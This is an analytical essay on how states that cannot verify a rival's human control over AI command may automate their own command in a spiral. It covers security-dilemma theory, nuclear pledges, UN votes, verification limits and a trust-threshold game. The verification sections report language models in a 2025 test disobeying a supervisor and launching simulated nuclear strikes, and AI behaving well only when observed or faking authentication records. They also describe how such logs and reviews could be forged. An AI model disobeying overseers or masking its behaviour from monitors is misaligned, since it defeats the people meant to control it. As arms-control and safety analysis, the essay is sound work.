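# Security-dilemma spirals over AI in military command: when a state cannot verify that its rival keeps humans in control

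## The security dilemma and hidden AI command

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. Scholars have used the idea since 1950 to explain how countries that did not want war still armed against each other. Some now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) in military command. A state that cannot see whether a rival has handed command decisions to AI may assume the rival has, and automate its own command in response.

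Two hypothetical states, A and B, face each other across a disputed strait. Both would rather have officers than software decide when to move forces and when to fire, and in both headquarters AI only sorts reports and suggests orders. A's intelligence service notices that B has bought a great deal of computing hardware for its command posts, and that orders went out within minutes in B's latest exercise. A well-drilled staff with good software could work that fast, but so could an AI whose decisions officers merely approve, and A cannot tell which it saw. A's planners fear losing the opening hours of a war to a faster opponent, so they let their own system send ships and air defences into position unless an officer objects within a minute. B's analysts see A's orders speed up, reason the same way, and let their own system act without an officer's veto. A's analysts then see B moving faster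 still and take this as confirmation that software controls B's forces, although that became true only after A had acted on the suspicion.

Every step in this sequence was a precaution. B began by keeping people in control when it could have automated, but its restraint did it no good because A could not confirm it by inspection or intelligence. Such unverifiable restraint is the source of the whole difficulty.

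### How much of a decision a machine can take

A headquarters can hand over more or less of a decision. Four arrangements mark out the scale:

1. AI advises. Software summarises reports, estimates what the enemy will do or ranks the options, and an officer writes the order.
2. AI proposes and a person approves. Software drafts the order, and nothing happens until an officer agrees.
3. AI acts and a person may stop it. The order goes out unless an officer objects in time.
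4. AI acts alone. Officers learn of the order afterwards, or when the forces move.

Moving from approval to veto reverses the effect of doing nothing, so a distracted officer lets an order through instead of holding it up.

The written procedure can also mislead. In an essay for CSIS, a Washington think tank, James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, points to studies of "automation bias", or undue trust in machines. People defer to a machine more readily as a task becomes more demanding, hurried and stressful, as most work in a command post does during a crisis. In another essay, for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson adds that overconfident operators may not notice when a system raises a false alarm or fails to give a real warning. An officer who receives forty proposed orders an hour has ninety seconds for each, so the machine may in practice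 be deciding nearly all of them even though the officer formally approves every one. Delegation therefore means giving an AI system the effective decision in strategic or operational command, whether by rule or because people approve whatever it proposes. Human control means that people have the time, information and authority to decide against the machine's recommendation.

Public debate about military AI has focused on single weapons, such as drones that pick their own targets. Unlike a faulty drone, which destroys the wrong thing in one place, a faulty command system can misdirect many units at once, and its errors can affect whether a skirmish becomes a war and when a war ends. Command also requires a different kind of judgement. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre write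 that human commanders can act sensibly on a broad instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous system will follow its programming even where the rules no longer make sense. Later systems handle loosely worded instructions far better, so this argument has weakened. Johnson's argument in the CSIS essay, that predictions deteriorate where examples are few, has aged less. No two nuclear-armed states have exchanged nuclear strikes, so an AI system meant for such a crisis would have to learn from simulations. No amount of data can settle which interests are worth soldiers' lives or when a government should sue for peace.

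Command is also harder for an outsider to observe than weapons are. A rival can photograph a drone, or recover one from a battlefield and take it apart, but a change in who actually makes the decisions inside a headquarters may not be visible in photographs.

### Where the security dilemma comes from

The German scholar John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that states, like many other groups in history, live side by side with no authority above them. Each has to worry about attack, so each gathers power to escape the power of the others, even if none of them wants anything its neighbours own. That makes the others less secure and compels them, in Herz's phrase, to "prepare for the worst". They gather power in turn, and since no group in such a world ever feels entirely safe, the cycle does not end by itself.

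The British historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at a very similar idea at the same time, though he traced the problem to fear and human sinfulness more than to the lack of a common government. He was also more pessimistic, arguing in *History and Human Relations* (1951) that statesmen and diplomats had no prospect of overcoming the mutual suspicion, as *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article about Herz, recounts.

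The American political scientist Robert Jervis thought that the dilemma was severe in some circumstances and mild in others, and most later work follows him. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined it as the problem that many of the means by which a state tries to become safer make other states less safe. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but few of a state's precautions are as harmless. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do so could also cut off other countries' trade and raid their coasts. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before 1914, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that British naval superiority posed no comparable danger to Germany, because no victory at sea would bring the British nearer to Berlin. Grey was right about Berlin, but the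 Germans knew that their colonies and trade were vulnerable to the British fleet.

In a 1976 book, Jervis contrasted two accounts of hostility that lead to opposite advice. In the spiral model, hostility grows from mutual fear between states that would both accept the status quo. Threats and build-ups feed the fear, so a government should show restraint where it safely can and try to reassure its rival. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of this model. Two governments that reason correctly can still end up in competition because each one's precautions really do endanger the other. In the deterrence model, the rival seeks gains and sees restraint as weakness to exploit, so only firmness can stop it.

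The two models differ in what they assume about the rival state. A security-seeking state prefers mutual restraint to automating alone, while an exploiting state prefers to automate whatever its rival does. An adviser in A would see the same rapid exercise by B under either model. If B is security-seeking, A should keep its officers in charge and find a way to let B know. If B is exploiting, it will use the advantage that A's restraint gives it, so A needs some response, though A can be firm without automating command.

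Each piece of advice does great harm when the rival is of the other kind. Jervis illustrated this with the years between the world wars. British leaders thought Hitler wanted limited grievances corrected, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a frightened Germany, but Germany was not acting out of fear, and the policy helped to ruin Europe. In the 1920s France had demanded much more security, with a larger army and quick reactions to any German assertiveness, and may have made the opposite mistake by feeding the hostility it feared.

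### Two conditions that sharpen it

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends first of all on how much a state would lose if it were exploited. A state that can survive being cheated has time to see what its rival does before responding, but one that expects to lose everything in the opening blow has to act on the first ambiguous sign. For AI in command, the relevant loss is what an army would suffer by being the slower side for a few days or weeks. If A could absorb that loss, its planners had no need to take the decision away from their officers because of one exercise.

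Jervis then named two conditions under which a gain in one state's security does most damage to the security of others, and the dilemma is worst when both hold. The first is that attack has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. States then gain by striking first, expect short wars, and cannot wait for clear evidence before they respond. The second is that defensive measures look like offensive ones. When the two can be told apart, states that want only to be left alone can recognise each other, get warning when a neighbour prepares an attack, and agree to ban weapons that serve mainly for attacking.

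It is disputed whether AI in command gives attack the advantage. Automated command shortens the time between seeing something and acting on it, which helps a defender intercepting missiles as much as an attacker launching them. Speed favours the attacker mainly when a first strike could destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. Jervis held that no such strike is possible between nuclear powers. Each can retaliate after being hit, which has the same calming effect as a strong defence, and neither has a military reason to react quickly to what the other builds. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the worry that advanced AI might change this by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could frustrate even an AI far more capable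 than people. But they observe that fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack even if the fears were groundless. Before 1914, for example, European general staffs believed that whoever moved first would win, and planned accordingly, but trenches and machine guns proved to favour the defender overwhelmingly. A mistaken belief that machine-speed command wins wars could have the same effect as a true one.

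The condition about appearances fits AI in command much more closely. Jervis classed warning systems as purely defensive because they help a state survive an attack but do not help it carry one out. Software that combines radar and satellite reports to detect an incoming strike is not purely defensive, since much the same software can find targets for an outgoing one. A system that launches interceptors in seconds could also be given offensive missiles to launch. At the disarmament talks of the interwar years, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. A foreign observer cannot see whether command software is set up for attack or defense.

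That last difficulty goes beyond Jervis's examples. Forts, cruisers and railway gauges were at least visible, and governments could argue about what they were for. AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting". Horowitz and Scharre, at CNAS, expected relative strength to become harder to judge as military power moved into software, but they also allowed that AI might make armed forces far more transparent if it were used to collect and analyse intelligence. If command posts became that transparent, much of the fear would lose its basis. Jervis thought inspection could ease the dilemma when each side was willing to cooperate if it expected the other to. A and B were both willing, but neither had anything to inspect.

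### What each side supposes the other knows

The security dilemma would operate even between governments that understood it perfectly, but most do not. Jervis traced the misunderstanding to an error in reasoning. Leaders know that their own intentions are peaceful and assume the rival knows it too. When the rival arms anyway, they see no innocent reason for it and conclude that the rival must be planning aggression.

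Jervis's example comes from the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO. Senator Tom Connally suggested to Secretary of State Dean Acheson that only a nation contemplating an attack had cause to fear the treaty. Acheson agreed, and referred any nation that felt threatened to the Biblical saying that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, any Soviet protest against the treaty, even an honest one, was evidence of guilt. Jervis thought relations later eased partly because American officials accepted that the Soviet Union might actually fear an American attack.

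Hidden AI command can lead to the same mistake. A's commanders have watched their own officers overrule the machine, and their government may have announced publicly that people make the decisions. So when B automates, they see no reason for B to be afraid and take its move as a sign of bad intentions. But B's analysts have not seen A's officers overrule the machine, and they know that any government could make the same announcement. Because B cannot verify A's restraint, it may misread A, and A may misread B's reaction if it forgets how little B can see.

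Jervis wrote that leaders who do not understand the security dilemma think they lose only money by building up their arms, so when in doubt they believe building more is the safe choice. When the buildup is in AI command, they also lose human control, which both A and B had wanted to keep.

### How the idea reached military AI

Horowitz and Scharre described most of this mechanism in their 2021 CNAS paper. Chinese writers had speculated about a "battlefield singularity" and American writers about "hyperwar", both meaning a point at which combat moves too fast for people to direct. Horowitz and Scharre warned that competitive pressure could push militaries towards that point and take people out of decisions, even if those militaries would rather keep them in. They quoted Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, who had wondered how the United States should respond if its competitors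 fielded machines that decided faster but worse. They added that the same pressure could affect algorithms that only assist commanders, and that officials could hasten machine-speed war by believing in it.

They used the phrase "security dilemma" more narrowly, though, to describe pressure to shorten the testing of new systems. A military that believes its rivals are about to field AI may cut its own trials short. If the rivals reason the same way, all of them field unsafe systems, and their haste makes the original fear come true. Their paper suggests the introduction of poison gas in the First World War as a precedent. It also describes how a spiral of delegation could arise, but they thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown, since what they saw in 2021 looked like ordinary adoption of new technology.

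Johnson named the problem the "AI-security dilemma" in a chapter of his book *AI and the Bomb* (2023), which is about nuclear-armed states. In his CSIS essay, he is cautious about how strong the effect will be and attributes to "several scholars" the assumption that the apparent benefits of moving first with AI will set off self-fulfilling spirals and upset deterrence.

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) draw on Johnson's book repeatedly, but their main subject is a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. They argue that such a race would speed up the automation of warfare, leave less time to decide in a crisis, and raise the prospect of governments delegating even the launch of nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances that they will not do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would honour such a limit, because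 the Soviet Union built a partly automated retaliation system known as the "dead hand" and a weaker state losing ground might find automation attractive. They grant that delegation could also make decisions more rational. They think that China does not appear to be racing to build superintelligence and that American insistence that it is could lead it to start, a danger Jervis would have recognised.

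The argument so far rests on theory and on comparison with older weapons. Neither can show that any two particular states are now automating command out of fear of each other, or that a government in that position would be wrong to do so.

### What an adviser has to settle

In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. He compared three cases, in which Britain alone built, Russia alone built, or both did, and found that building was the better choice. Jervis noticed that Nicholson had left out the case in which neither side built, which strongly biased the result. An adviser on AI in command who leaves out the case in which neither state automates will likewise favour automating.

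To judge mutual restraint fairly, an adviser has to work through several questions in order, because each answer depends on the earlier ones. The first is what rivals have promised about human control and how much of it anyone can check. The rest has to be estimated, so the second is how probable the rival's restraint must be before restraint is the better choice for one's own state. Some will argue that no estimate is safe enough and that a prudent state should act as though the rival had certainly delegated command to AI, and the adviser has to decide whether that is sound. The adviser then needs to examine the evidence about the actual rival, and whether its build-up is a response to fear or has causes that would operate anyway. Only then does it make sense to choose a response, including responses that leave one's own officers in charge, and to ask how a state can reassure a rival that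 cannot look inside its headquarters, and which agreements or crisis channels would help both sides hold back.

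## What rivals have promised and what can be checked

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly said that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, quotes statements by the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, and gives none from Israel or North Korea. Most of these statements cover only the decision whether to use a nuclear weapon, so a state could fully honour its statement while software ran much of the rest of its command.

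### What the nuclear powers have said

The United States has made one of the broadest promises. In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. In 2012 the Pentagon had defined "in the loop", for weapons in general, to mean that a human operator must select specific targets and authorise the attack. Because the promise includes "informing", it covers at least some of the warning and analysis that goes to the president. The Trump administration renewed the promise in May 2026, in a report for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but without the words "all actions critical to". It is hard to tell whether the omission matters. Congress adopted a narrower version in the defence act for fiscal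 year 2025. The act protects the principle that people must act to execute a president's decision, but its passage on that principle does not mention what informs the decision.

The Pentagon seems to have given up little by making the promise. Chris McGuire, who suggested it while working at the White House in 2021, recalls in the transcript of ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI* that defence officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would let AI make such a decision. He thinks the sentence got into the review almost because they had more pressing things to argue about.

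For the NPT review conference of August 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in a working paper that uses nearly the same wording as the American review. It does not mention AI, as Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, points out in an endnote (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Two months earlier, Britain's defence AI strategy had promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves Britain free to use AI in those systems. France's report to the 2026 NPT conference refers back to the commitment in the 2022 working paper.

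On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the United States' own statement, theirs does not cover the information a leader uses to make that decision. Pranay Vaddi, then the White House official responsible for arms control, told ChinaTalk that it was much simpler than the American statement and that he would not call it an agreement. Both governments did include the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, which Vaddi counted as a win by the standards of arms control with China.

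China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for people to take ultimate responsibility and for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", not just nuclear weapons, to prevent unauthorised actions. But the quoted passage does not define "relevant", and a headquarters that had deliberately authorised its software to issue orders could argue that nothing unauthorised had happened.

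Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it regards human control over weapons with AI as an important constraint, and that the person who decides to use force is responsible for it. In the same document it opposed writing "meaningful human control" and several similar terms into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia assigned human involvement and judgement a "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons, under strict oversight by the highest leadership. A decisive role for humans could still leave a great deal to machines, and Russia inherited the Soviet "dead hand", a semi-automatic system for nuclear retaliation.

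India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control. In October an Indian delegate repeated the principle at the UN but conceded that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan supports the principle and wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse it.

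These are all political statements. According to a 2026 paper from Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches missiles by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

### How they voted

The UN General Assembly made a larger demand in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, usually cited as Resolution 80/23, which it adopted on 1 December 2025. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including any part that uses AI. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies under which AI may not start a decision on nuclear use, and to tell other governments, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", how they carry those policies out. The resolution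 provides for no inspections, so even if a state complied fully, its rivals would have only its own report to rely on.

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it.

| Vote on Resolution 80/23 | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|
| Against | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Abstained | China, India, Pakistan |

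Four of the six governments that voted against the resolution had already said they did not mean to automate launch decisions, so a vote against should not be taken as a sign that a government does. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a January 2026 commentary by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, reports several governments' reasons. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command. Russia thought it too early for the Assembly to take up the subject because the nuclear powers had not yet discussed it among themselves, and China abstained for similar reasons. Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked differences in how nuclear states run these systems and how much they disclose. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the opponents wanted to keep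 even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. If so, the opponents will promise that a person makes the final decision but resist outside demands about the systems around that decision and about what they disclose.

The Assembly also passed a milder resolution on military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Russia and the United States were among the five opponents, according to the United Nations press release. The resolution provides for informal exchanges in Geneva. A year later, 75 states at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for complete human control over nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to ETV Bharat's Telugu-language Indian news report *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

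### What the promises leave open

American doctrine, as Shanahan describes it, divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once a decision is made. Government statements focus on deciding. Only the American, British and French statements touch on monitoring, through the word "informing", and the three governments' joint text of 2022 limits this to "critical" actions.

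The pledges therefore leave early warning largely open to AI. McGuire thinks it "profoundly wrong" to read the pledges as a ban on AI in nuclear command, and expects AI to bring large benefits in early warning. The benefits may well be large, since better warning could prevent a false alarm. But a leader with a few minutes to respond has almost nothing to go on except the warning system's reports, and if software has already classified a radar track as an incoming missile, much of the decision has been made before it reaches a person. Using AI in planning raises the same difficulty over a longer period, because compiling a leader's list of options also means choosing what to leave out.

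Shanahan worries most about systems outside nuclear command. An intelligence summary that a language model drafted for some other purpose could end up in a nuclear assessment without anyone mentioning its origin. He wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought AI was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems.

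The widest gap in what rivals have promised is conventional command. In a 2026 interview with the online magazine War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp said that the Pentagon was giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than AI in planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said it had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. So the American military is adopting AI fastest where its government's pledge on nuclear use does not apply. Conventional and nuclear command are also not fully separate. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the American strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed services includes integrating nuclear command as one of its lines of effort.

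The latest UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with only a promise of further discussion within two years. About 100 countries had backed regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026). Even a treaty on such weapons might do little about a headquarters where software sends orders to ships and aircraft with human crews.

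### Why a rival cannot check

Arms control has worked best when inspectors had something to measure. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they had to distinguish the SS-20, a Soviet missile the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed and which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by counting neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, argue that nothing comparable exists for AI.

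Suppose that, of the two states across the strait, A and B, B has kept its officers in charge and lets A look as closely as A likes. A starts with satellites, which it can use to count B's launchers and follow its ships, but not to see whether officers or computers make the decisions. The computers may be in a building that has housed computers for twenty years, so satellite images may show no change.

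B's computing hardware, which helped to alarm A, is also weak evidence of whether humans are in control, because the same machines can draft orders for an officer or send them out directly.

The next step would be to inspect B's command systems from the inside, which B would normally refuse. States conceal few things more carefully than how orders reach their forces. Vaddi called the way militaries are integrating AI "a well-kept secret", and Mennesson and Harjani describe nuclear command systems as isolated and opaque by design. But suppose B agrees. A's inspectors see officers at their screens and a button that an officer must press before an order goes out. They read the program and find a setting that requires the officer's approval. Everything they find is accurate that day, but B can change the setting a few minutes after they leave, or plan to change it on the first day of a war.

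B's government may not know whether its own forces keep humans in control. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, expect officers under heavy pressure to change their systems' settings without permission, for instance by raising the share of decisions that the AI handles automatically. If that happened in B's command posts, the government would believe its assurance to A, but the assurance would be false.

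Finally, B hands over the AI model itself. Researchers cannot yet predict from a model's internal numbers how it will behave in a new situation. Fujimoto and Benz report that methods for doing so are not mature enough to produce evidence that experts across the field would accept. They also recount a 2025 test of twelve language models, in which some disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Those models are now old, but researchers still cannot prove how a model will behave. A model may also behave well because it is being observed. In *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, the trade publication Help Net Security compares this to malware that stays inactive when it detects a test environment.

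This last obstacle matters less here than the others. A can focus on whether a proposal can reach B's forces without a person deciding on it, which depends on wiring, permissions and working habits. A does not have to predict everything the model might propose to know whether people control those forces. This is a smaller problem than verifying an AI system's behaviour, but nobody has solved it.

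### Approval without control

Operators' working habits are the hardest part to check, because a person who approves every AI proposal can satisfy a pledge of human control without exercising any. The Pentagon's 2012 definition requires an operator's authorisation but does not specify how long the operator must spend reviewing the proposal.

In their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras argue that sensors and automated weapons require decisions faster than people can make them, so officers clear the queue by approving recommendations in bundles or by ceasing to question them. Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli intelligence officer on Lavender, a system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. He gave each target about 20 seconds, did dozens a day, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another officer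 recalled that there were always more targets, with "another 36,000 waiting". Hill and Gerras conclude that the human role in fast wars will often be an illusion, and that militaries should reconsider insisting on it. An adviser can accept the first claim and reject the second, because the queue depends partly on how many proposals commanders allow the machine to generate.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, but draws a milder lesson. She argues that the machine should sometimes act, as when US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 because the flight computer handles that moment more reliably than they do. She recommends better testing, training and rules about responsibility. But launching an aircraft is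 a narrow task with a known right answer, unlike deciding whether to answer a naval incident with force.

Nominal human control looks the same from outside as real control. A high approval rate doesn't show which one a state has, because officers should approve most of a good system's proposals. The difference is whether officers reject the bad proposals, and a rival has no ordinary way to find that out.

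### Why honest states may refuse inspection

Better inspection might make promises easier to check, but it can also endanger the state being inspected. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arms to show that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Often no arrangement meets both conditions. They trace this trade-off through Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

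The trade-off between verification and security is extreme for command systems. If A's inspectors could establish that B's officers really make the decisions, they would probably also learn where the command posts are, how orders travel, how long an officer takes to decide, and what kinds of false report would deceive one. A could then use that knowledge to paralyse B's forces at the start of a war. B therefore has good reason to keep inspectors out even when it has nothing to hide, so A cannot conclude from a refusal that B is hiding something. The trade-off should be milder where a state's forces can survive without secrecy about command. A state whose missile submarines are safe at sea can explain how their crews authorise a launch, provided it does not reveal where the submarines are.

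Perry World House gives another reason states put off the subject, which is that they want to keep their options open while a technology is new. It cites Justin Key Canfil's *The Opacity Trap* (2026), a study of why states wait to govern emerging technologies. A general staff that has not yet learned what AI will do for its commanders does not know what it would give up by accepting limits. In military command, however, waiting makes inspection harder, because each year of adoption ties the software more closely to everything else in a headquarters. An inspector who might have examined one program in 2026 may later have to examine a hundred that depend on each other.

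Perry World House thinks such obstacles are real but often overstated. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would not be out of date within months, and some of the standards for testing military AI are already public because much of it has commercial origins. Both points make it easier to write rules, but they don't give a rival a way to see whether a particular headquarters follows them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes the difficulty of verification and makes the more modest suggestion that states manage the risks through limits they impose on themselves (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025)).

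### Partial remedies and how to cheat them

Most proposals for verification begin with sharing records. Help Net Security, summarising Fujimoto and Benz, lists model weights, code, training data and logs, with privacy protections so that no country has to hand over everything. It also suggests tracking computing power the way inspectors now track nuclear material. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants states to report regularly on AI in nuclear operations and to accept independent audits (Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*). He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A government that wanted to cheat could get around any of these measures, though some would be harder to evade than others.

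Logs would show who approved each order, how long the officer took and how often officers refused. Cryptographic seals can reveal whether anyone altered an entry afterwards, but not whether it was true when it was made. Software could imitate human review by waiting ninety seconds before recording an approval in an officer's name and rejecting one proposal in twenty. Orders could also travel over a second network that keeps no log, or keeps one for domestic use only. Help Net Security describes a subtler failure, in which a military AI produces correct authentication records and confirmations from an ally while its internal reasoning moves towards a pre-emptive strike. An accurate log of response times would also be useful to an enemy.

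Test records are better evidence of whether officers control decisions. A headquarters can feed its officers proposals with deliberate errors and count how many they catch, which measures control in a way that an approval rate cannot. If officers caught 45 of 50 planted errors when they had ten minutes for each proposal, but 12 of 50 when they had one, a rival would learn far more from those figures than from any declaration. But B could choose its best officers, run the trial on an older version of the software or publish only the good results, and few armies would reveal which errors their officers miss. Sharing only the method and a summary would expose less but also prove less.

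Physical separation works best for nuclear launch. If no cable connects the AI system to the launchers and two people must turn keys by hand, an inspector can examine hardware instead of software. Cheating would also be slower than changing a setting, because installing a hidden bypass would take engineering work and involve people who might talk. But the inspection cannot show that a human made the decision to launch, since the crew's order could come from a general who approves whatever the machine suggests. Separation also suits conventional command poorly, because modern forces depend on fast data links.

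European armies have invited foreign observers to exercises since the Cold War, and observers in a command post could see whether officers discuss, delay and overrule what the AI system proposes. But B could slow the software for the week of the exercise or rehearse a few disagreements, so observers might not see how the command post normally works. Even a staged exercise would show that B's staff can work without the system, a skill armies lose without practice. B would find it harder to prepare for an unannounced visit, and so would be less likely to allow one.

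Tracking computing power would reveal a large new system, but A found that it would not reveal how much authority the system has. An update can remove a firebreak, as it can any software setting.

These measures are stronger evidence together. One log is easy to forge, but it takes many people to forge logs, test results and observed exercises that agree with each other and with what the rival's intelligence service finds independently, and there are many chances for a mistake. Even then, the evidence covers only peacetime. B's officers may control everything until a war starts to go badly, and no record made beforehand can show what they will do then.

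### A checklist for claims about human control

The grades below assume the methods available in 2026 and a rival willing to let observers in. If the rival refuses, most of the partly checkable claims become uncheckable.

| What the rival claims | Can an outsider check it? | Evidence, and its weak point |
|---|---|---|
| "We have pledged human control over nuclear use." | Yes | The published text, which shows what the state promised and nothing about its conduct |
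| "We support international rules on this." | Yes | Votes and statements at the UN, although a vote against may have other motives |
| "Our doctrine requires a person to approve orders." | Yes, that the rule exists | Published doctrine, which officers may not follow |
| "People must act by hand to launch our missiles." | Partly | Inspection of the launchers, which could miss a bypass |
| "Every order passes an approval step." | Partly | Logs, which may be incomplete or false |
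| "Our officers catch the machine's mistakes." | Partly | Trials with planted errors, if the state has not chosen the officers and the results |
| "Our staff can fight without the system." | Partly | Observed exercises, which a state can rehearse |
| "No second system bypasses the one we showed you." | No | An inspector can find such a system but cannot prove that none exists |
| "AI does not shape what our leaders believe in a crisis." | No | AI output can enter an assessment without anyone recording it, and the leaders themselves may not know |
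| "We will not switch approval off in wartime." | No | The claim concerns a future decision |

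## How much trust restraint needs

A can learn something about B's headquarters, but not whether B's officers would still be making the decisions on the first day of a war, so it has to act on a probability. If A's analysts see a 60 per cent chance that B keeps people in control, A's best choice depends on how much it would lose by wrongly trusting B and how much by wrongly distrusting it. A simple game can express this dependence exactly.

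The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the game to study mistrust between states. Each player knows what it wants, but not what the other wants. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents Kydd's game with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and -1 and reports an experiment in which people played it for money. The same payoffs can also be used to model AI in military command.

### Four outcomes and their values

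A and B each decide whether to keep human control or to automate, without seeing the other's decision. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, using the usual letters from game theory.

| Outcome | Letter | Value if A is security-seeking | Value if A is exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep human control | R | 2 | 1 |
| A automates, B keeps human control | T | 1 | 2 |
| Both automate | P | 0 | 0 |
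| A keeps human control, B automates | S | -1 | -1 |

The numbers have no unit. Doubling all four, or adding 10 to each, would change no decision, because only the gaps between them matter.

If A is security-seeking, its worst outcome is to be the only side still waiting for officers to decide. If B is security-seeking too, each state does best by matching the other's choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's example of two hunters who must work together to catch a stag, although either can catch a hare alone.

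If A is an exploiting state, it is better off by 1 if it automates, whatever B does. Two exploiting states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both automate and get 0, although mutual restraint would have given each of them 1.

The decision is therefore easy for an exploiting state but difficult for a security-seeking state that does not know which kind of rival it has.

### Deriving the threshold

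Let p be the probability that B keeps human control. If A also keeps it, A gets 2 with probability p and -1 otherwise, for an average of 3p - 1. If A automates, it gets 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an average of p. Restraint is the better choice when 3p - 1 is greater than p, which is true when p is above 1/2.

For any four values the same steps lead to

trust threshold = (P - S) / ((P - S) + (R - T))

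P - S is what A gains by automating if B has automated, and R - T is what A loses by automating if B has not. Both are 1 with the values in the table, so the threshold is 1/2. If A is 60 per cent confident of B's restraint, it should keep its officers in charge.

Economists who study conflict usually ask instead how much mistrust is compatible with peace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, derive a maximum tolerable level of mistrust equal to one minus this threshold. They add that trust has to be mutual. Suppose everyone knows that A is security-seeking, but A gives B only a 40 per cent chance of being so. A will automate, and B, expecting this, will automate too, even though it knows A is security-seeking.

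Trust above the threshold does not guarantee restraint either. If A and B are both security-seeking and each is nearly sure that the other is too, but each expects the other to automate this year, both will automate and both will have predicted correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when the two sides choose at the same time, this bad outcome remains possible at any level of trust, and high trust only makes a good outcome possible as well.

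So an adviser has to estimate both trust, which is the probability that B is security-seeking, and the probability that B restrains. The threshold applies to the second probability, which will usually be lower because a security-seeking B may automate out of fear.

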